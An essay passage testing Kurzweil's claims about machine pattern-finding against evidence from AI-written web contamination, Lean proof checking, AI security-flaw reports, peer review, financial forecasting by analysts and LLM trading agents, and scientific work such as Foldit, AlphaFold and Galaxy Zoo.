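Developers may train on other models' output without meaning to. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year. They analysed 5.1 million pages and corrected for errors in AI-text detection. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked.

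Contamination by AI text makes claims harder to check. Fifty web pages making the same claim look like fifty sources, but if one model wrote them all, they provide little more evidence than one page. Contamination can also spoil tests of a model's knowledge, since a model trained on the questions and answers can score well from memory. AI text isn't necessarily wrong, though, and a page counts as containing it even if a person wrote the page and used AI only to edit it. Developers also select their training data, and older human text remains available, but filtering helps only partly because a trait can pass between related models through text with no visible trace of it, as the owl experiment showed.

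### Proofs that a computer can check

These problems matter less where a result can be tested without relying on another model's opinion. Mathematics has the best such test. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The check is the same whether the author is a professor or 10,000 agents. The kernel itself could contain a fault, so programmers have written separate checkers that can verify the same proof.

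The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant to prove. If someone formalising a theorem about fluids accidentally writes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, so Lean would correctly accept a proof that establishes nothing about fluids. Some definitions also differ from ordinary usage. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers. People therefore still have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

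In *Liquid tensor experiment* (2020), the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others to do this kind of check on a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he wasn't completely sure of the proof and doubted that many people would go through the details. Volunteers led by Johan Commelin confirmed the hardest part in Lean within six months and finished the whole theorem in July 2022. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours on the Navier–Stokes proof, which suggests that putting a proof into checkable form now takes far less effort, although the two proofs are very different.

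### Security flaws

Software security is a harder case. A test program can often show within seconds that a flaw makes software crash. But someone also has to work out whether an attacker could use the flaw, whether it is already known, and how to fix it without breaking anything else.

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in widely used software, including more than 1,000 open-source projects. One version of Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic calls independent human review the "rate limiting step". According to the security company VulnCheck, only 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers five months into the project, and Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed.

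Maintainers need time to fix a flaw after they learn of it. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that, at an earlier stage, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them. The true number may have been higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The low share of fixes also doesn't mean the reports were wrong, since many maintainers are volunteers with other work to do. According to eWeek, a serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

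Some of the work was also unnecessary. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, three of the project's totals fell in November, largely because many reported findings turned out to duplicate others from the project. Duplicates had reached the maintainers even though a single company was running the search.

### Research proposals

Nobody can run a program to check whether a research proposal is good, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models agree with experts. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals that a model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because the researchers were confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the higher-scoring proposal 60% of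 the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts.

With 92 pairs, scores from guessing have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from luck. Two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

The experts' judgments aren't a firm standard either. Before discussion, they agreed only 53% of the time, and agreement reached 77% only after the researchers filtered out the less clear-cut pairs. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. A model that disagreed with the experts could be right, but there would be no quick way to show that.

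### Sharing checks and corrections

A defender of Kurzweil and Hinton could reply that machines can share corrections and checking methods as quickly as mistakes. An agent can correct the note about the bank's dates in seconds, and every agent that reads it afterwards will have the right format. Retraining people who have learned a wrong procedure takes much longer.

The reply works best where checking is automatic. Anyone can run Lean to check a finished proof, and once a theorem is in a shared library, later users can use it without checking it again. Similarly, when Composer habitually issued invalid commands, Cursor could correct this for all users at once by changing the scoring.

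Software security provides some support as well. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies control their own code and pay people to maintain it, so they can act on a report sooner than volunteers working in their spare time, but users still have to install the patches.

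But a checking method may not work as well in a new subject. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims that two models had both accepted. When given one false claim and one true claim of the kind it had trained on, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time. On unfamiliar kinds of claims, it did so 64 to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Copying this detector to a million machines would be quick, but every copy would have the same weakness.

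Copies of a model that share a misconception are also unlikely to detect it. By the time someone does, other developers may have trained their own models on the wrong answer, or people may have published it. Correcting the original model won't correct those other models or publications.

### Peer review and replication

Human checking is slow and misses many errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of several papers and sent them to about 600 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. On average, reviewers found fewer than three of the nine errors in the first paper, and training barely helped.

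Reviewers also disagree about which work is good. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence had two committees at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, independently judge the same 166 papers. They reported in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. Committees accepting papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%. So the 77% in TASTE is roughly what one might expect from experts, and an AI could match them without being a perfect judge.

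People can take years to correct shared errors. In 1998, *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The journal did not fully retract it until 2010.

People's mistakes may be less alike than models' mistakes. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people is equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. But the comparison favours people because the majority human view defined the right answer, so a misconception shared by most people would not have counted as an error.

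A replication collects new data, which no number of reviewers can do by rereading a paper. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of some 270 researchers, repeated 100 peer-reviewed psychology studies for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. AI agents could run many such replications when the experiment takes place on a computer, but when it needs patients or laboratory animals, they would have to wait for the results as people do.

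## Are people badly equipped to find patterns in financial data?

Kurzweil's second reason for expecting machines to surpass humans was that people evolved to recognise faces, objects and speech, but not patterns in financial data. People do struggle to combine many variables, and they see trends in random numbers. But machines have beaten professional analysts only narrowly, and sharing a discovery in finance can destroy its value.

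### Kurzweil's claim and his own test

Kurzweil wrote that human skills rest mainly on massively parallel pattern recognition, in which huge numbers of brain cells work on a pattern at once. He added that once engineers have fully mastered the methods, machines can apply them to "any type of pattern". This assumes that the difficulty of finding patterns in financial data lies in the human brain and not in the data.

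He was already testing the idea at FatKat, a company he started in 1999. In remarks published in Partisan Review (2000), he described a million simulated investors, each with its investment rules encoded in software "DNA". They competed on real market data. The software deleted those that failed to beat the market average and bred the others, giving each offspring some rules from each parent. Kurzweil accepted that prices are partly random but believed these methods could find patterns in them.

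A method like this needs protection against luck. If none of the million investors has any skill, and each has an even chance of beating the average in a given year, about 980 of them will still beat it ten years in a row. Kurzweil's book describes a similar problem in engineering. Jon Bird, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The winning design was a radio that picked up the hum of a nearby computer, and it worked only at that spot on the table. A trading rule can likewise fit past prices by accident.

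FatKat's returns seem never to have been made public, so the fund isn't evidence for either side. Fortune (2007) reported that it had been trading for about a year and that its investors included the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and a former finance chief of Microsoft. Kurzweil declined to say how the fund was doing, citing the US financial regulator's rules. Khosla called himself a very happy investor but gave no figures.

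Kurzweil also pointed to Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which has a better-documented record. According to Fortune, it had averaged 36% a year after fees since 1988. This is good evidence that quantitative methods can find profitable patterns, but weaker evidence that people can't, since people designed the methods.

### What people see in numbers

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues measured how many interacting variables a person can consider together. Each problem showed a bar chart, and participants had to pick the description that matched it. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students with experience of reading such data. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and prefer them more strongly when the cake is carrot than when it is chocolate. In a three-way interaction, this difference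 between carrot and chocolate might also be larger when the cakes are iced.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. With five-way interactions, participants did no better than guessing. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables is about the limit. An overloaded worker may simplify the task and leave something out, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. An investor might do the same when judging how interest rates, exchange rates and a company's debt, size and industry jointly affect its share price.

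Analysts use spreadsheets to split a problem into smaller ones, but the experiment made this hard to do. The limit therefore applies to what someone can hold in mind at once. It handicaps investors only if the profitable patterns depend on many variables acting together.

People also find patterns that aren't there. *Is It Real, or Is It Randomized?* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2010) describes a 1988 experiment in which Yoram Kroll and colleagues asked 40 people to choose between two assets whose returns were random. The participants were told this and could check it, but many still kept inventing and discarding theories about trends. In experiments on forecasting prices and exchange rates, Werner De Bondt found in 1993 that people tend to see trends in past prices and expect them to continue.

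People did better in Hasanhodzic and colleagues' own experiment. They built an online game that showed two moving price charts, one real and one made by shuffling the real chart's price changes into random order. For example, changes of +1, +1, −1, −1 take a price from 0 to 1, 2, 1 and back to 0. Shuffled into +1, −1, +1, −1, they take it from 0 to 1, 0, 1, 0. The final price is the same, but the second path is more jagged. If the order of the changes didn't matter, nobody could tell which chart was real.

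The game used eight kinds of data, including stock indexes, gold and corn, each given an animal name to hide what it was. Players saw about 35 pairs of charts in each contest and learned immediately whether each guess was right. The 78 players made 8,015 guesses. They did better than chance on all eight kinds of data, and for each kind the probability of doing so well by guessing was at most 0.5%. Professional experience made almost no difference, as players who worked in finance were right 73.6% of the time and the others 72.2%.

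One player said that the real chart was smoother in some contests and more jagged in others, and that after a little practice the choice often took less than a second. Hasanhodzic and colleagues think the immediate feedback made this possible. Investors rarely get such feedback. They may wait a year to learn how a decision turned out, and even then can't tell how much was luck.

The experiment shows that people can see some real structure in financial data. But recognising a real chart is much easier than predicting its next move. Big price changes, for example, tend to come in clusters, which shuffling breaks up. A trader who notices a cluster can expect another big change but doesn't know whether it will be up or down. Hasanhodzic and colleagues suggested that the human eye might be better than computers at recognising real charts, but they didn't test any program. A program could presumably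 measure jaggedness to tell the charts apart, as the players did by eye.

### Analysts against machines

Professional stock analysts are a better test of Kurzweil's claim than players of a game, because they have training, computers and colleagues. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an AI analyst to compete with them. It combined several machine-learning methods and drew on company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of company disclosures, news and social media. It had no access to the analysts' forecasts.

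Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024) reports that the AI was more accurate than analysts in 54.5% of forecasts of twelve-month stock returns between 2001 and 2018. Some of the analysts' errors come from predictable biases, such as optimism about companies whose business their employers want. By this account, the AI's share was 53.5% after the researchers corrected for bias, but Alpha Architect, an investment firm that summarised the paper, puts that share at 54.5%.

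The AI therefore lost more than four times in ten. Its overall lead is also partly due to how it was developed. Cao and colleagues wrote in their 2021 working paper that they kept improving the model until they were confident it could beat analysts as a whole. An ordinary linear regression beat only 19.3% of the analysts' forecasts, so the analysts were not easy to beat.

The AI did best when there was a lot of public information to process. Analysts did best with small companies, companies whose shares trade less often, and companies whose value lies mainly in things like research and expertise. They were also more likely to beat the AI when a company or its industry was in trouble. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such events, which gives a model few examples to learn from. Analysts at large brokerages did better than others, probably because they had more resources as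 well as more ability.

A model that also received the analysts' forecasts beat the AI working alone in 54.8% of cases, according to Alpha Architect. It avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. So the analysts knew something that the AI had not found in public data. Analysts improved when new kinds of data became available, such as satellite images of shops' car parks, but mainly if their employers had invested in AI. This evidence supports Kurzweil on the value of machines for large volumes of data, but it also suggests that people can contribute to financial forecasting.

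Another comparison, *Man versus Machine Learning* (2023) by Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, used a random forest to predict company earnings. The forest averages the forecasts of 2,000 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample. Each tree sorts companies into groups through a series of questions, such as whether last year's earnings per share were above a certain level, and forecasts the group's average for every company in it. The inputs included share prices, past earnings, 67 financial ratios, four measures of the economy and analysts' own forecasts.

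Analysts' forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so for earnings further in the future. But they contained information that the other inputs lacked, and van Binsbergen and colleagues call them a crucial input to the machine's forecast. Part of the machine's success depended on human work, as it did with Cao and colleagues' combined model.

Biased forecasts don't necessarily come from a flaw unique to human brains. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) found that machine-learning forecasts of earnings had almost no bias one year ahead but overreacted strongly two years ahead. It also shows mathematically that even a rational forecaster who adjusts optimally for noisy data will fail the usual tests for bias. After about 2013, as machine learning spread, analysts with technical training began to overreact more.

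### Tests that already contain the answer

Van Binsbergen and colleagues also reported that investors could profit by betting against the analysts' errors. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa re-examined this strategy in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* (2025). Its alpha, or return beyond what its exposure to known risks would explain, was 1.54% a month. They traced this to look-ahead bias, which occurs when a test uses information that nobody had at the time of the supposed decision. Once they removed the bias, the alpha disappeared. Simple linear models also forecast earnings as accurately as the random forest, so in this case there was no sign of a valuable pattern too complicated for traditional methods.

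Look-ahead bias can enter through the choice of what to test. *Real Time ML* (2024) gives the example of asset growth, a company characteristic that helps predict stock returns. Researchers published this finding in the 2000s, so a program that uses it to simulate trading in the 1980s has a clue that investors then would have been unlikely to pick out. Published predictors also tend to have unusually good past results, because failed predictors are harder to publish.

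The list of stocks can also contain information about the future. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports that an equal investment in each of today's large companies would have gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Today's list includes companies that are large because their shares have risen since then, and nobody had that list in 2020.

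Testing language models on past events brings a further problem, because their training data may include what happened next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) discusses a headline about a US government loan to Kodak to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Kodak's shares rose by about 318% the next day. A model asked to predict the headline's effect may instead reproduce the rise from its training data. Removing the company's name helps but may leave enough detail to identify the event. Signs of memorisation in the models' forecasts fell sharply for events after their training data ended.

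*DatedGPT* (2026) estimates how much difference this makes by comparing models trained only on text from before a given date with versions also trained on later text. For three models, the later text increased the average return of a portfolio based on the model's estimate of market sentiment by 10%, 17% and 64%. The safest test therefore uses events that happen after training, although this usually makes the trial short.

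### Language models on live markets

Early trials of this kind were encouraging. *StockBench* (2025) tested models over four months that their training data did not cover. Most beat buying and holding stocks, which returned 0.4%, and several made more than 2%. Models trained to reason at length did not reliably do better. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), some agents made money trading stocks and cryptocurrencies in real time, often more than buying and holding would have made. One gained 8.61% on Tesla shares.

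A trading agent's success in one trial doesn't predict much about its success in the next. In 50 days of live trading, *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that agents that did well in one market often did not do well in another, and that high scores on general tests of language models didn't guarantee good trading. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes an agent that came first in a contest to trade Tesla shares, gaining 13.5% in under seven weeks while the shares fell 14.7%. Its developers warn that rankings over such short and volatile periods are unstable.

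*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system gained 34.5% over five and a half months in 2026, compared with 14.4% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. But this was a practice account with no real money, and its largest fall was bigger than the fund's. The account also used fixed fallback rules, so its return is weak evidence of how well language models can pick stocks.

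Results from larger trials are less favourable. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded their users' real money for three weeks in a market of 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies that usually begin as jokes). The agents showed no ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall. A second group, which traded mostly with pretend money from June to August 2026, showed no such ability either and lost money overall.

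The most careful comparison is in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. Beta is the part of a return that comes from rising and falling with the market. None of the paper's 91 runs produced a statistically significant alpha. In the 2026 test, no model averaged more than 8.1%, while the index fund gained 12.1%. A simple rule that makes no forecasts and buys whatever has been rising gained 19.0%.

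When the test replayed the 2020 crash, the agents also made the familiar human mistake of selling near the bottom and buying back late. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its lowest point in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

A single run can't prove that an agent lacks skill. Each run covers about a year, and chance gives its alpha a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, so only an alpha of around 14% would be distinguishable from luck. Detecting a real advantage of 3% a year with this much noise would take about 23 years. The average over all the runs is more informative, and it suggests that the agents' stock picks added nothing and may have cost them money.

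These trials tested general-purpose language models, not specialised systems like Medallion's. They are evidence against the idea that a machine good at finding patterns in text will automatically find profitable ones in prices.

### Why financial data are hard for any learner

Investors can't predict most price movements from anything they could know beforehand. Today's prices contain very little information about tomorrow's, whereas a photograph of a face contains plenty of evidence that it shows a face. If a rule correctly predicts whether the market will rise or fall on 51% of days, it takes about 10,000 trading days, or 40 years, to distinguish the rule from a coin toss with reasonable confidence.

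*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018) compared many methods of predicting stock returns and found that machine learning improved on traditional ones. But in the version published in 2020, even the best neural network explained only about 0.4% of the variation in individual stocks' monthly returns. *Diverging Roads* (Grammig, Hanenberg and colleagues, 2020) found that relying on financial theory worked better than machine learning for forecasts one month ahead. For forecasts a year ahead, only the random forest did substantially better than theory.

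When the data contain so little information, a more elaborate method may not give better results. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), by Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal, compared 14 ways of calculating the best mix of investments with simply putting the same amount into each. None of the 14 did consistently better across seven sets of data.

For 25 assets, the standard calculation requires estimates of 25 average returns, 25 measures of how much those returns vary, and 300 measures of how pairs of assets move together. Some assets will have done well in the past by luck, and the calculation puts too much money into those. Faster computers don't reduce the amount of data the calculation needs to beat equal weighting, which DeMiguel and colleagues estimated at about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

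Even with centuries of data, the early part might no longer apply. Faces look much the same as they did in 1990, but companies, laws and investors' habits have changed. Fortune (2021) reported that AI-driven hedge funds had earned 34% over three years, compared with 12% for hedge funds in general, and that such systems can do very well while trading conditions are stable. In January 2021, when small investors organising online drove up the price of GameStop and other shares, a few of the AI funds lost more than 10% in a month. The losses may have come from their holdings in small American companies.

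Markets also contain rivals who are looking for the same patterns. In *A Smarter Computer to Pick Stocks* (Duhigg, 2006), Andrew Lo, who later worked on the price-chart game, said that investors were in an arms race in which more competition meant smaller profits. He also warned that an investor who doesn't know why a program works won't notice when it stops working. Once enough investors act on a pattern, their trading changes it. Speech recognition doesn't have this problem, because people don't change how they pronounce a word when a computer learns to recognise it.

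### When everyone knows the pattern

Suppose a pattern reliably shows that a $100 share will be worth $105 next month. The first investor to discover it can buy at $100. If a million investors learn of it at once, they will all try to buy, and the price will rise towards $105 almost immediately. The prediction was right, but almost nobody can make money from it. By contrast, a doctor who learns to recognise Addison's disease loses nothing when other doctors learn to recognise it too.

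David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured this loss in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They took 97 characteristics that researchers had reported as predictors of stock returns. For each, they calculated the return from buying stocks with high predicted returns and betting against those with low predicted returns. They then compared these returns across three periods: the one the original researchers had studied, the time between the end of that period and publication, and the time after publication.

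| Period | Average return, relative to the original study | Example: a predictor that first earned 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 100% | 1.00% |
| After the study's data ended, before publication | 74% | 0.74% |
| After publication | 42% | 0.42% |

Most investors couldn't have read a study before its publication, so the first fall (26%) is a rough upper limit on how much of the original return was luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall, 32% of the original return, to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. Returns fell less when the stocks were risky or expensive to trade, as one would expect if trading weakens the pattern.

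The effect may not be universal. In *Anomalies across the Globe* (2020), Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller examined 241 predictors in 39 stock markets, and the United States was the only country where returns reliably fell after publication. Elsewhere, trading on the patterns may have been too costly or difficult. Even in the US, part of the return survived. Publication also helps prices reflect more information, which makes them a better guide to what companies are worth, a benefit that investors' profits don't measure.

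Kurzweil's two arguments therefore conflict in his own example. The more widely machines share a profitable pattern, the less each of them can earn from it. A fund can still share what it learns among its machines, as long as outsiders don't find out. But copies of one model working for different customers could make a pattern unprofitable even if nobody publishes it. If they read the same news, draw the same conclusion and place the same orders within seconds, the first few trades will move the price against the rest.

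## Are people badly equipped to find patterns in scientific data?

Scientific data offer a simpler test of Kurzweil's claim about evolution than markets do, because a protein doesn't change shape when somebody learns to predict it. In *Sources of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Thomas Sargent (2023) accepts much of that claim. Drawing on the psychologist Steven Pinker, he argues that evolution left people with misleading intuitions about biology, statistics, economics and physics. For example, people judge rare risks badly because their ancestors had little use for the odds of rare events.

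Sargent then points out that, paradoxically, the main tools of machine learning come from these same four subjects. FatKat borrowed from biology when it bred simulated investors, and many training methods measure error with a form of entropy, a quantity physicists developed to describe heat. People invented all of these tools despite their poor intuitions.

So evolution can limit what people grasp at a glance without limiting what they can work out with training and equipment. But Sargent's main examples, Galileo, Kepler and Darwin, show what people can do at their best, not how often they do it. Aristotle's mistaken theory that heavier bodies fall faster lasted about 2,000 years. A machine that could correct such a mistake in an afternoon would have a large lead over people, even if they would eventually have corrected it themselves.

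### Turning numbers into pictures

Galileo's clocks were too crude to time a falling ball, so he slowed the balls by rolling them down a ramp. According to Sargent, he recorded the times and distances in a table, graphed them and noticed that the distance grew with the square of the time, whatever the ball weighed.

Graphs help because people are much better at seeing shapes than at seeing relationships between columns of numbers. The planets are a good example:

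| Planet | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Length of year (Earth = 1) | Log of distance | Log of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | −0.412 | −0.618 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.183 | 0.274 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.716 | 1.074 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.980 | 1.469 |

Few people would see a rule in the distances and years. On a graph, however, the logarithms lie on a straight line that rises 1.5 units for every unit across. This is Kepler's third law:

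length of year = distance^1.5

The equation replaces the whole table and also works for planets that Kepler had never heard of.

A graph can also show patterns that summary statistics don't. In *Graphs in Statistical Analysis* (1973), the statistician Francis Anscombe made up four small sets of data with the same averages, spread and best-fitting line. On a graph, one is a loose cloud around the line, one is a smooth curve, one is a straight line with a single stray point, and one is a vertical stack with a single point far away.

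Graphs extend human perception, but they have limits. A graph shows two or three dimensions, plus perhaps colour and size, and people have trouble with more than about four interacting variables even with a chart. Somebody also has to think of the right graph to draw.

### Protein folding as a game

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, led the development of Rosetta, a program that predicts the shape by searching for the fold with the lowest energy.

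Volunteers ran Rosetta on their home computers, where a screensaver showed the protein folding. Baker recalled in the interview *Protein designer David Baker* that some of them wrote in to say the computer was doing a poor job and they could do better. He and his colleagues turned the program into Foldit, an online game in which players pull and twist a model of a protein and score more points the lower its energy is.

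In 2010, the game's developers reported a test on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. The players and an automated Rosetta procedure started from the same rough models. The players' best-scoring predictions were closer to the true structure than Rosetta's for five proteins and about equally close for three. Rosetta's were closer for the other two, but still basically wrong. The median error was 3.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) for the players and 4.4 for Rosetta.

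The players' clearest win was on a protein in which two neighbouring strands started in swapped positions. They got within 1.4 ångströms of the correct structure, compared with 4.5 for Rosetta. Fixing the swap meant partly unravelling the protein, which made the score worse before it got better. The successful players persisted because they could see where the move would lead, whereas Rosetta tried some half-swapped versions and discarded them because their energy was high. Only 8% of players managed the swap, so the crowd did well because of its best members, as in Henrich's model of how skills survive in large populations.

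According to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the top five solo players had at most a high-school background in biochemistry. They applied their sense of how solid objects fit together to molecules far too small to see. An evolved skill can therefore be useful well outside the tasks it evolved for, which Kurzweil overlooks in his claim. But the players needed a partly correct model to work on, and did badly when they had to fold a featureless chain from scratch.

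Players could also pass on some of their skill. *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players* (2011) describes a feature that let them write their strategies as "recipes" that other players could run and modify. Players wrote more than 5,400 recipes, and the two most popular closely resembled a method that scientists had developed independently but not yet published.

### How AlphaFold overtook both

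AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, overtook both the players and Rosetta in 2020. Its median error was 0.96 ångströms at that year's CASP, a contest held every two years to predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not published. The next best entrant's was 2.8. The Foldit test used other proteins and a slightly different measure, but the gap between the results is too large for these differences to matter much.

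AlphaFold relies partly on a pattern that nobody could see by rotating a model of a protein on a screen. Suppose the amino acids at positions 12 and 80 touch when a protein folds, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. If a mutation reverses the charge at position 12, the protein may hold together only if the charge at position 80 reverses too. Across thousands of related proteins from different species, the two positions will then tend to change together, which is a clue that they touch. A protein with 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs of positions to compare.

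Biologists had understood this principle since the 1990s and had also gathered the data. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971, and from large collections of protein sequences. At the archive's estimate of about $100,000 per structure, repeating the experiments would cost some $17 billion. DeepMind's researchers also trained the network on about 350,000 of its more confident predictions, which it could make only after learning from the experimental structures. *Homology modeling in the time of collective and artificial intelligence* credits CASP, another human institution, with motivating researchers to improve their methods.

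DeepMind then published AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, so a biologist can now look up a structure without running the network. This fits Kurzweil's picture of one machine mastering a skill for everyone.

For most single proteins with a stable shape, structure prediction is close to solved. In the 2024 round of CASP, at least one entrant got each fold right. The hard problems in 2026 include proteins that move between several shapes, large assemblies of proteins, and how a protein binds to a drug unlike any in the training data. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, reported more than twice the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of drug binding. It has kept the system private, so other researchers can't build on it as they did on AlphaFold 2.

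People still contribute, mainly when they have an experimental image to interpret. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a contest in which 469 Foldit players, two trained crystallographers, 61 undergraduates and two automated programs modelled a yeast protein from the same X-ray data. A team of players produced the most accurate model, once the organisers had excluded parts with no fixed shape. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* reports that players could not solve one protein's structure from computer models alone, but did so when they also had a map from an electron microscope. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) reports that players could still improve published models that were based on experiments.

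Foldit players have designed new proteins too. According to *Recent advances in de novo protein design*, the game's developers made 146 of the players' best designs in the laboratory, and 56 folded properly. Baker's group has since moved much of its own design work to AI programs such as RFdiffusion.

### What a network found in the eye

Foldit players and AlphaFold were looking for something biologists wanted to know, but researchers at Google found a signal that eye specialists didn't know existed. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. It also estimated patients' ages to within 3.3 years on average.

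In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Parsa Delavari and colleagues investigated whether the network had detected something people can't see. They trained their own network to recognise sex, made images showing which parts of a photograph influenced its answers, and used those images to identify 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine held up in a second set of photographs, and five of those held up in a third. In men, for example, the blood vessels were longer in total and had more branches.

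They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance beforehand but improved significantly afterward. So human eyesight could pick up at least part of the pattern once someone said where to look. Doctors had probably never looked for it because they can ask a patient's sex. This is a limit on attention more than on perception, and the experiment shows that people can learn to see what a machine has discovered, although teaching them takes the usual time and effort.

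### What volunteers found in the sky

In 2007, astronomers launched Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sorted nearly 900,000 galaxies by shape. Software had already measured the galaxies' colour and brightness, but it could not reliably tell a spiral from a smooth ellipse. More than 100,000 people made over 40 million classifications. Because many people judged each galaxy, the astronomers could average out individual mistakes.

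The volunteers also noticed things that nobody had asked them to look for. Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, asked about a blue smudge near one galaxy. It was a huge cloud of gas, still glowing from the light of a quasar (an extremely bright galactic centre) that has since faded. Other volunteers collected small, round green objects, which astronomers identified as compact galaxies forming stars unusually fast. Software could have searched for either kind of object if anyone had known to describe it.

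Human perception also introduced an error. Volunteers reported more spirals turning anticlockwise than clockwise, which would have been startling if true. When the astronomers showed them mirror images, the volunteers still reported too many anticlockwise spirals, so the excess came from the volunteers' perception.

Experts cannot be relied on to notice the unexpected either. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small lumps that might be cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average lump, and 20 of the 24 radiologists missed it. Van Arkel was browsing, while the radiologists had a specific target, and this may explain much of the difference.

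Astronomers now use both volunteers and machines, because recent telescopes produce far more images than volunteers could sort alone. In 2024, nearly 10,000 volunteers classified galaxies from Euclid, a European space telescope, and astronomers used their answers to train a network called Zoobot. Zoobot then classified more than 380,000 galaxies for the mission's first major release in March 2025.

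Machines have also begun to find oddities. In January 2026, the European Space Agency reported that David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez had used a network called AnomalyMatch to search nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble telescope's archive in two and a half days. The network picked out what was worth looking at, which had been the volunteers' great strength, but the two astronomers still had to check its top candidates by eye to decide which were real. They found more than 1,300 unusual objects, over 800 of which had not appeared in the scientific literature.

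### Cues that happen to work

A network may learn a different cue from the one its developers intended. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from different hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% in the US National Institutes of Health collection. A network trained on both could therefore score well by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

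Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking X-rays only by where they came from would score 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their networks could identify the source of an X-ray almost without error, partly from metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. The networks usually performed worse at hospitals they had not trained on.

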